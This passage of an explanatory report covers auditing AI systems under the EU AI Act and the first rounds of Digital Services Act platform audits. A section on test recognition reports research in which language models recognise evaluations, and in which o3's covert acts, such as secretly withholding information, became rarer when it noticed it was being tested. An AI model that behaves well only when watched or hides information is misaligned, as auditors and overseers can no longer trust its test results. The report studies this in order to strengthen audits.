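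An authority can get access to source code only as a last resort, on conditions similar to those for a notified body that wants to inspect a model. It must need the code to assess compliance with Articles 9 to 15, and must first have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Google had lobbied for a similar limit in 2021, arguing that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. For the ranking tool, starting with the data and tests seems reasonable, because the auditor can learn more from them than from most of the code.

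A more serious gap is that Article 74 mentions source code but not a model's parameters, which notified bodies can inspect under Annex VII. A neural network's source code may be a few hundred lines, while everything the system learned is in its parameters. An authority could argue that its general powers under EU product law, which Article 74 leaves intact, cover the parameters, but a provider could dispute this.

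Member states will also have to spread the necessary skills across several offices. Financial supervisors will normally check banks' credit scoring, and data protection authorities, or bodies that meet equivalent conditions, will check systems for policing and migration. The European Union's 2026 amendments go further for systems that the AI Office supervises. The Office can enter a company's premises, question its staff, and order the company to provide access to its system and explain it. It can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an investigation or inspection. These powers come closest to what Casper and colleagues mean by outside-the-box access.

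An equality body, or another body that protects fundamental rights, can also make a reasoned request for tests under Article 77 if the documents it obtains through the market surveillance authority are not enough to establish whether a provider or employer has broken equality law. According to *Article 77 powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, the market surveillance authority must then organise the tests "within a reasonable time" and closely involve the body that asked. An equality body could therefore insist on testing career breaks even if the vendor never had. The article gives it no right to query the tool on its own, and the Act does not define a reasonable time.

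The AI Act gives researchers no general right of access. To test the ranking tool, a university team would need cooperation from the vendor or an employer that uses it, or an appointment as an expert by an authority. Otherwise, the team could submit applications to real vacancies, but it would see only who got an interview and could not separate the tool's ranking from the recruiter's decision.

### An audit of a hospital robot

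Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026), in *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, applied the Act's requirements to real robots that clean hospital ventilation systems. The robots use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Lucaj and colleagues translated legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after deployment into audit criteria for each stage of the robots' life. They had no harmonised standards to follow and also had to take account of machinery law and rules specific to the robots' use.

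They found that an audit can improve a system and help with compliance if it begins early in development. They also concluded that existing audit methods are insufficient for robots, because most were designed for software that does not operate in physical space. The audit's evidence from simulation can support a claim of compliance, but it cannot guarantee that the robot is safe in a real hospital. The robot's learned control policy is also opaque, so an auditor cannot read it to find out what the robot will do when a real duct differs from the simulated one.

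Simulated runs are easy to produce, so the statistics can look better than they are. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to certify a failure rate under 5% with 90% confidence. Its worked example uses a simulated environment, and the certificate applies only there. It also suggests adding runs while certification still looks possible. An auditor who does this has to plan for it in the calculation, because checking the result repeatedly and stopping at the first pass increases the chance of certifying an unsafe robot.

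*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends reporting the difference between the simulated and real failure rates, together with its uncertainty. In an invented example, a cleaning robot completes 10,000 simulated runs and 40 real ones without an accident. The observed difference is zero, but the upper limit on the accident rate is 0.03% in simulation and about 7% in reality. The 7% limit is too low if all 40 runs took place in the same building. Twenty hospitals that each used the robot once a week would add about 1,000 real runs a year. If none of these ended in an accident, the real-world limit would fall to about 0.3%, but only after the hospitals had used the robot for a year.

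## Behaviour that the documented tests miss

An audit that starts from the provider's documentation works well for finding errors in it but badly for finding what it leaves out. The auditor reads what the system is for, which risks the provider foresaw and which tests it ran, then compares those statements with the system. She is likely to miss a use the provider never mentioned, a system that behaves well only during the test, or an update released after she has left. Similarly, a thousand hospital runs without an accident are evidence only about one version of a robot doing the job its maker described.

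### Uses outside the intended purpose

The provider writes the intended purpose, so it largely decides what there is to test. It must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The definitions reproduced by the European Commission describe this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. But the provider also draws up the list of such misuses, so an auditor who works through it will test only what the provider thought of.

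Suppose a retailer bought the ranking tool to hire shop staff and now has to cut 20 of its 200 jobs (the numbers are invented). Its HR department uploads the employees' records and dismisses the 20 people with the lowest scores. The top 60 includes 30 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women, so a test of shortlisting would give an impact ratio of 1.00. But the bottom 20 are 6 men and 14 women, because the tool treats parental leave as a gap in employment, so women are more than twice as likely as men to lose their jobs. A bias test in the vendor's file could be accurate and still miss this, because the tool's stated purpose was to pick people from the top of the list.

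It is unclear how the Act applies to this case. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a similar retailer that reconfigures a screening tool to assess employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds video analysis. These changes are likely to count as a "substantial modification" if they were not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and take on the provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment.

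The retailer that only uploads staff records has not changed the software. A substantial modification requires a change to the AI system, and Article 25's separate rule on changing a system's purpose covers only systems that were not already high-risk. An authority could argue that feeding the tool a new kind of record changes the system. If that argument fails, the retailer has still broken its duty to follow the vendor's instructions, but nobody has to assess the tool for use in dismissals.

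A vendor can also deliberately narrow the scope of the tests by how it states the system's purpose. Adding "not for decisions about existing staff", for example, removes a whole set of tests. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission wants providers to state a "clear and unambiguous" purpose. That helps the auditor, but a vendor can still word a clear purpose so that it avoids inconvenient tests.

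She can compare that sentence with the rest of what the vendor supplies. Sales material counts as part of the intended purpose, so a brochure that promises "insight into your whole workforce" contradicts the instructions. An import button for attendance records also strongly suggests a use beyond them. Support requests and employers' logs may show that customers are already ranking their staff, but they won't reveal a use that nobody has tried yet, which she would have to think of herself.

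### Tools built on general-purpose models

A tool built on a language model can do many things its documentation does not mention. If the ranking tool has a free-text box, a recruiter could ask it which applicants are likely to take parental leave soon. The model may well produce an answer, although the file contains no test of such questions.

Schnurr compares two companies that license the same general-purpose system. One uses it to build software that filters job applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The other gives it to all employees as an assistant, and some in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether the second company is also a provider. A low threshold for provider status would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers, which Schnurr considers disproportionate. A high threshold would leave the summaries untested,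 even where a recruiter reads nothing else. The Centre on Regulation in Europe published the paper in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold.

An auditor of the assistant would find no earlier assessment of how it performs in hiring, because its developer never sold it for hiring. The problem grows if the developer lets it plan and use other software. An assistant with access to the company's mailboxes and calendars might start sorting applications as part of a larger task. Schnurr points out that Article 25 fits this case badly, since it rests on the assumption that someone chose the new purpose.

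When a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the 2026 amendments oblige the original provider to supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. An auditor should ask for that agreement early, because if the provider cannot learn from the model's developer where the model fails, its own risk file will probably omit those failures.

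### When a company manipulates the audit

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software relied on signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test it switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had left the software out of its applications for certification, so a reviewer who compared the documents with the laboratory results would have found that they agreed.

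Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board, a method that did not require them to know the software existed.

An AI vendor can manipulate a test more easily than a carmaker can, because auditors usually query the system through a connection that the vendor runs. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who relies only on this connection cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, since a fair tool could have given the same answers. An auditor with white-box access still has to confirm that the model she inspects is the one customers use.

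The auditor needs a second source that the vendor does not control, even an imperfect one. Suppose the vendor changes its answers for 10% of the women in the audit. The auditor asks employers for the decisions that 100 of these women actually received and compares them with the vendor's answers. Small updates or errors in the records will cause innocent disagreements in perhaps 2% of cases, so she should expect about two disagreements from an honest vendor and about 12 from the dishonest one. If she suspects manipulation at six or more, she will wrongly accuse an honest vendor less than 2% of the time and miss the manipulation about 2% of the time.

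*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies a vendor that must stand by every answer it has given but may change everything else. How much an audit constrains such a vendor depends on the kind of model the vendor uses. Suppose the auditor knows that a hiring tool shortlists every applicant with more than a certain number of months' experience, and that the number is between 1 and 500. If each query halves the range, nine queries are enough to find the number, and the vendor cannot then treat any applicant differently without contradicting itself.

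An auditor who knows a large neural network's answer for one nurse can infer very little about its answer for the next. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), by Augustin Godinot and colleagues, proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries does better than choosing them at random. Many models in common use are close to that extreme, so auditors are unlikely to be able to replace large samples with a few well-chosen queries.

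Knowledge of the task can help an auditor detect answers that a company has altered for the audit. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor decides in advance which models she could reasonably expect and checks whether the company's answers fit one of them. For the ranking tool, she could have experienced recruiters rate a set of CVs. If the tool's answers in the audit are very different from theirs, the vendor may have adjusted them to balance the figures. The mathematics assumes that her expectations are correct, so that an honest company never looks dishonest. In practice, a tool could look suspicious because it is better than the recruiters. She should also keep the ratings secret, because a vendor that knew them could adjust the tool's answers to match.

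*Fairness Auditing* (2026) adds a limit on how many cases the auditor can check. It derives lower bounds on how much manipulation a company can achieve even if the auditor chooses those cases as well as possible.

This work shows what a company could do, mostly for simple yes-or-no decisions, but it is not evidence that AI vendors do it. An auditor who relies only on the vendor's interface should still state in her report that her conclusion assumes the vendor is honest.

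### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently in a test even if nobody at the company arranged for it to. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The model may recognise a test because its training data described well-known tests, or because the request is tidier than real ones. The vendor may not know that this is happening, so it is not necessarily deceiving the auditor, as it would be if it sent her special answers.

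If an auditor gives a language model one file containing a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name, the file is easy to recognise as a test. She should submit each CV separately, so that the model never processes both CVs in a pair together.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews early evidence that models can recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested during an information retrieval task, and its later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often identify their precise purpose. Needham and colleagues measured this ability more systematically in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge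 which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group reached 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

Those models are well out of date, and the measurements depend on details of the method. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) compared transcripts of tests that developers currently report for their frontier models with transcripts from various kinds of real use. The choice of model used to generate the replies in the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the results, and could change which models ranked as most aware of being tested. A prompt that drew out this awareness well in one model could do little better than chance in another. An auditor who reports that a model did not recognise a test may therefore just have used the wrong prompt for that model.

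A model's ability to recognise tests matters to an audit only if it changes how the model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) examines this effect. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert acts, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of such acts in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned being tested. Covert acts became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

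The auditor can at least calculate how much her evidence could be weakened by a model recognising that it is being tested. Suppose a language model passes all 300 tests but mentions in 80% of them that it is being tested. In the worst case, it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so only the other 60 tests are evidence about normal use. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from 1% to about 5%. The model may have recognised more than 80% of the tests, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it.

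Li and colleagues' benchmark also measures how easily models detect particular tests, so an auditor could use it to drop the most obvious ones. Researchers with white-box access can also check a model's internal activity, rather than its written output, for signs that it recognises a test.

### Changes after the audit

An auditor's conclusion can also go out of date. The Act deals with this by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current customer will keep using the system. Article 3 defines this as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with Articles 9 to 15 or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of such changes.

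Under the European Commission's text of Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The recital explains learning as automatic adaptation, so this exemption may not cover a vendor whose engineers retrain the ranking tool every quarter. The vendor can still argue that it planned the retraining, which would take the change outside the general definition of a substantial modification.

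Schnurr describes four smaller changes to a screening tool and leaves their status open. The arguments on each side might run as follows.

| Change | For a new assessment | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of entry-level jobs | Nobody tested it for the other jobs | The purpose is still recruitment, and the software is the same |
| The HR department retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | Its performance may shift between groups | The data are of the same kind as before |
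| The employer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied these settings for employers to use |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy may change significantly | The initial assessment may have covered such updates |

Since the Act exempts planned changes from reassessment, providers have a reason to plan broadly. Schnurr calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who has to pay for reassessments later. An auditor should check how the plan limits changes. A plan that says only "The model may be updated periodically" permits almost any change. A useful plan specifies which data the vendor may use for retraining, which tests the new version must pass, and what happens if it fails.

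Tests that compare each new version only with the previous one can also miss a gradual decline. The ranking tool shortlists 4% fewer nurses with career breaks, within the vendor's limit of 5%. If the plan allows each version to be up to one percentage point worse than the one before, the gap could reach 10% after six updates without any update breaking the rule. The vendor should compare each version with the one it originally assessed, or keep 5% as an absolute limit.

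Even when a new assessment is due, it may be narrow. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules lets manufacturers skip tests on aspects that a modification does not affect, and under internal control the vendor decides which aspects those are. Schnurr recommends that the AI Office publish criteria and lists of examples in its planned guidelines on substantial modification, as the EU's medical device experts have done for software. An auditor could then check the vendor's decision against a list, although it would not settle every case.

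Some systems get worse without being modified. If applicants start writing their CVs with AI, the ranking tool may no longer be able to tell good ones from bad. This does not trigger a new assessment, because the applicants changed and the tool did not. The employer's settings can matter just as much. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, interviewing only the top 5% instead of the top half lowers women's impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.66.

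A system can also fail because of an update to a different system. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first program recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned, and its accuracy improves. The second program now receives estimates on a different scale from the ones its maker tested it with, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Separate audits of the two programs could both be correct and still not detect this problem.

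### Who has to notice

Article 72 obliges providers to monitor their high-risk systems throughout the systems' lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, they must include its interaction with other AI systems, which would cover the hospital case. Providers base this monitoring on a plan in the technical documentation.

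The original Act would have made the Commission's template for post-market monitoring plans binding. The European Union's amendments made it voluntary, partly to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. The template is due by 2 September 2027. Article 72 does not specify which figures providers must monitor, how often, or at what threshold they must act. It mentions data that deployers "may" provide, so providers might not receive any.

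Deployers have their own duties, which begin on the same dates as providers' high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the authority.

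These duties depend heavily on the provider's documentation. The employer monitors "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if the instructions do not mention career breaks, it can reasonably monitor something else. As worded, the duty to stop and report applies to risks from use that follows the instructions, so it would not cover the retailer that ranks staff for dismissal. Employers' duty to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work may be more useful in that case, because a works council that learns of the plan is likely to ask what the vendor tested.

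Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page, this duty applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, with further cases such as credit scoring. A public hospital that hires nurses with the ranking tool would have to describe how it will use the tool, whom this affects and what could go wrong. The assessment could include facts the vendor does not have, such as how many of the hospital's applicants have taken career breaks. The retailer has no such duty. Article 27 also allows deployers to rely on an assessment the provider has already made, and a busy hospital may do so.

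Under Article 73 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*), providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool can qualify. But discrimination is harder to notice than an injury caused by a surgical robot. A rejected nurse sees only her own case, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of rejections. An auditor should treat an empty incident file as weak evidence that a hiring tool doesn't discriminate, unless the provider can show that it checked for discrimination.

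### Unannounced tests, monitoring and repeated audits

| Problem | Unannounced tests | Monitoring of real use | Repeated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use outside the intended purpose | Help only if the tester thinks of the use | Help if the logs record what users upload | Help little if they start from the same file |
| A company that manipulates audits | Help if the company cannot pick out the tester | Helps if the data come from customers | Help little through the same interface |
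| A model that recognises tests | Help partly, since artificial inputs may give the test away | Helps, because there is no test to recognise | Help little, and a familiar test may be easier to recognise |
| A change after the audit | Help, but only for the day of the test | Helps once there are enough cases | Help if every release triggers one |

European authorities already have the power to test without warning. The EU's general law on market surveillance lets them obtain product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to use this power remotely. An authority could subscribe to a CV-ranking tool as an invented employer and submit CVs like any other customer. This resembles the on-road emissions tests that the EU has required for new car models since 2017. A private auditor has no such power, and the vendor's terms of service may forbid undercover tests.

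A language model could detect that CVs are invented even if the vendor does not know who sent them. Real applications would be harder to identify as a test. An authority could resubmit some that an employer has already received, with names and addresses removed. It would need a legal basis for using the applicants' data, and it should check that removing these details does not make the test detectable.

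Monitoring works best when it covers many applicants. In the earlier calculation, an auditor needed about 855 people in each group to detect a difference between selection rates of 30% and 24%. An employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants a week would need almost nine weeks to collect that many. A vendor that pools data from 50 such employers would need less than two days, but the pooled average could hide a serious problem at one employer. Neither the employer nor the vendor usually learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well, so monitoring can reveal a shift in who gets selected long before anyone can establish whether the tool has become less accurate.

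The value of repeating an audit depends on the interval. If a fault is equally likely to appear on any day of the year, a yearly audit will find it six months late on average. In that time, a tool that scores a million applicants a year will have scored half a million. Employers may also have deleted the logs from the first half of the year, since they are required to keep them for only six months. It makes more sense to repeat the audit with each release. The vendor already has the thousand pairs of CVs and can run them through every new version before customers get it, at almost no cost. The auditor should then keep some of the pairs secret and replace them after each use, so that the vendor cannot prepare for them.

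## What the mandatory audits of large online platforms have found

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the Act every year. Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024, and the third round is now coming out. Anyone can read and compare the reports, which makes them the best evidence in the EU on how compulsory audits of algorithms work.

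### From risk assessment to published reply

The broadest duties are in Articles 34 and 35. Every year these services must assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors, and must take measures to reduce them. The auditor has to cover these duties and all the more specific ones in other articles, such as those on how users report illegal posts.

The Commission set out the audit procedure in Delegated Regulation 2024/436. The platform gives the auditor access to its data and tells her which benchmarks it uses internally. She then reaches a separate conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If she cannot reach a conclusion, she issues a disclaimer of opinion and explains why. As Google notes in its reply to its second audit, an auditor who gives anything less than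 a plain "positive" should recommend measures and, where applicable, a timeframe.

The platform has a month to respond in an audit implementation report, in which it either accepts the recommendations or justifies rejecting them. It sends the audit report and the implementation report to the Commission and publishes both, leaving out confidential details if necessary.

An audit does not bind the Commission, which can investigate a platform itself. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) sets out the stages: requests for information, a formal investigation, preliminary findings, and a final decision that can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A company can avoid the fine by agreeing to binding commitments.

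### What "reasonable assurance" means

A positive conclusion requires reasonable assurance, the higher of two levels of confidence in professional auditing. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states that the platform complied. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that she found nothing to suggest a breach. Neither level is a calculated probability, so neither can be compared with the 95% confidence that an auditor can calculate from 300 clean tests.

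The first-round auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of matters other than past financial accounts. Solarova and colleagues list five ways of gathering evidence under it. The examples here concern a platform that must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling.

| Technique | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, settings or samples of code | Reads the code behind the "no profiling" setting |
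| Observation | Watches someone carry out a procedure | Watches an engineer change the setting |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Asks the product manager what the setting does |
| Confirmation | Gets evidence directly from a third party | Asks a supplier which user data it receives |
| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure herself | Changes the setting on her own account and checks the feed |

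These techniques come from financial auditing and suit systems that do the same thing every time. For example, Facebook has to confirm receipt when someone reports illegal content. Its auditor, EY, inspected one such report and found that the confirmation went out automatically. One success statistically rules out only failure rates above 95%, but auditors accept such a test because a simple program that works once will normally work again. This reasoning fails for a recommender system, the software that chooses which posts each user sees, because it treats every user differently and keeps changing.

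### Four reports on three duties

Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round audit reports, about 180 pages in total, covering August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers chose three duties that an auditor cannot check from documents alone. A platform must let users choose how it recommends content, including an option without profiling (Articles 27(3) and 38). It must not show minors ads based on profiling (Article 28(2)). It also must not show anyone ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation (Article 26(3)).

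| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that users could easily find and change the option | Could not get enough evidence on all the changes to the system during the period |
| No profiled ads for minors | Stated that it had validated how YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors | Reached no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
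| No ads based on sensitive data | Relied on a list of permitted targeting options that excludes such data | Relied on a contract that makes the party controlling the data responsible for it | Tested that the system blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

These checks test different things. Finding the option in the menu does not establish that it changes the feed. EY's comparison for YouTube was better, but it did not report how much the recommendations changed. A keyword filter might block an ad that mentions diabetes but still let an advertiser reach people who watch videos about insulin pumps.

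An audit's findings can depend on how the auditors define a term. The ban on showing profiled ads to minors applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and Meta's auditors took this to mean the user's stated age. A 14-year-old who signs up as a 20-year-old therefore gets an adult's ads, and the audit cannot detect this. Meta has a legal argument for this reading, because Article 28(3) does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor, but a platform may already hold data that contradict the stated age.

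According to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the professional journal Compact, the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 under which self-declared age is no longer sufficient on its own. The guidelines do not prove EY wrong, because they came after the audit, are not binding, and concern the general duty to protect minors in Article 28(1), not the ban on profiled ads.

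Solarova and colleagues also found that platforms got worse results when their auditors admitted gaps in the evidence. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions on points it acknowledged it could not establish. EY gave YouTube positive conclusions even though its report contained no statistics to support its claims. If this pattern is general, platforms have a reason to prefer less candid auditors.

But this pattern comes from only four reports, and KPMG wrote just one of them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of candour from other differences between the two firms or between the platforms. KPMG may also simply have applied the rules correctly, since an auditor cannot give reasonable assurance without sufficient evidence.

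The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing error rates. They could not check whether the auditors did the work they reported. They also left out the platform X, whose auditor was the most critical in the first round.

### What the auditors declined to judge

To assess compliance, an auditor must decide what the law requires. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY avoided this decision in its report on Facebook by copying the text of the law as its criteria and adding Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. The report does disclose Meta's definitions. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and for Facebook this starts at seven violations in a year, which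 lead to a 24-hour block.

This approach can hide a fault. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep a user's choice of a feed without profiling. EY did not mention the problem and had not considered whether Article 38 requires the choice to last. Holznagel accepts that audits would become more subjective if auditors interpreted the law themselves, but sees this as an advantage, because regulators, companies and campaigners could then argue about a stated standard.

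In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended or precisely enough. Holznagel objects that such a suspicion should lead to more testing. The delegated regulation requires tests only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts", but there were many grounds for doubt about recommender systems, including research, press reports and evidence from whistleblowers.

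The largest gaps in the audits concern duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six provisions for TikTok. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces the practice of withholding conclusions to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. Albert adds that auditors fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

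Article 37 allows for an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion, but Holznagel points out that it does not expressly let auditors skip a duty because it is under investigation. EY also could not cite a lack of access, since it reported that Meta had cooperated fully. If the possibility of unseen evidence were reason enough, auditors could hardly ever reach a conclusion, because a journalist or a former employee might also have evidence they lack. By December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice.

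FTI Consulting, which audited X, reached conclusions despite an open investigation, and its conclusions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks were negative. Among other failings, FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks. X said it had assessed data-related risks separately but could not produce that assessment. However, FTI largely audited documents and procedures.

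X rejected FTI's recommendations on these duties, partly because, it said, the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired BDO for the second round, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Every firm in this small market could see that the most critical auditor of the first round had lost its client, although changing auditors is legal and other European audit rules periodically require it to protect independence.

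### The second and third rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the conclusions in the second round of audits and compares them with those from the first. KPMG audits some of these platforms, but the counts come from published reports, so others can check them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
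| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Negative conclusions on individual duties nearly halved in the second round, which KPMG describes as a steady improvement. But the percentages add up to 100 without disclaimers, the cases where an auditor reached no conclusion, so they evidently leave those duties out. When X replaced FTI with BDO as its auditor, several negative conclusions disappeared from the total, whether or not X had changed anything. The second round also includes four services that had never been audited.

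Wikipedia appears to have gone from being the only service with no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty within the article. One negative conclusion can therefore count several times, which may explain part of the change.

The results also differ widely between duties. Negative conclusions on recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25%, depending on the provision, to none. They rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell users promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how they can challenge the decision. The difference may partly reflect how easy each duty is to check, because auditors can count late notifications but have no agreed measure of whether users have real influence over a feed. On the main duty to assess systemic risks, 32% of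 services got a positive conclusion, 45% got a positive one with comments and 5% got a negative one. Auditors reached no conclusion for the other 18%.

There is little sign that auditors' methods improved as much as the results. More reports now contain a table with a conclusion for each duty, but KPMG found that auditors still described their testing inconsistently and had no common approach to the protection of minors. All of them did at least some "substantive" testing of recommender systems, which means examining actual cases and results, because no platform's internal controls were good enough to rely on alone. KPMG does not report whether anyone tested the systems over several weeks with realistic accounts.

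Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, reviewed the third round on 1 December, before all the reports were out, so there is no full count yet. Most companies now compare their protection of minors with the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which gives auditors a criterion that the platforms did not write. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Auditors can repeat such a finding, but only the authorities can order a change.

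### Comparing the audits with the Commission's findings

In Gujarat, researchers rechecked auditors' readings to measure how often the auditors were wrong. The Commission's investigations could provide a similar check on platform audits, but the auditors reached no conclusion on most of the duties where the Commission has since taken action.

| Commission's action | Subject | What the auditor had concluded |
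|---|---|---|
| X: €120 million fine, December 2025 | Advertising archive and verification badges | No conclusion in 2025 (BDO) |
| X: investigation still open in December 2025 | Systemic risks | Negative in 2024 (FTI), no conclusion in 2025 (BDO) |
| TikTok: binding commitments, 2025 | Advertising transparency, including a public archive of ads | No conclusion on the archive in 2024 (KPMG) |
| TikTok: accusation of a breach, July 2026 | Safety of minors | No conclusion in 2024 (KPMG) |
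| Meta: preliminary findings, December 2026 | Assessing and reducing the risk of scam ads | No conclusion in 2024 (EY) |

The cases are not fully comparable. X says BDO's report covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, whereas the Commission had been investigating compliance with the duties behind the fine since 2023. One case against TikTok ended with commitments from the company, without a final decision that it had broken the law. The accusation about minors, reported in MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026), came two years after the end of the period KPMG audited.

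The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) describes millions of scam ads that users in the EU saw billions of times. Meta allegedly did not adequately assess scammers' tactics, such as using AI-generated images of public figures who seem to recommend an investment. The Commission also found that the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. If the Commission is right, an auditor could have noticed this by comparing one year's assessment with the previous one, without testing any algorithm. Meta can still contest the findings.

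On the same day, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) covered Facebook and Instagram's tools for reporting illegal content. In its first audit of Facebook, EY had also given no conclusion on the main provision about those tools.

Positive conclusions are just as hard to verify. Auditors leave out the duties that the Commission investigates, so the Commission has not closely examined most of the duties they approve. The two sets of findings hardly overlap, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The Commission could create overlap by rechecking a random sample of positive conclusions, or by telling auditors that an open investigation is no reason for a disclaimer.

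### Audits with simulated users

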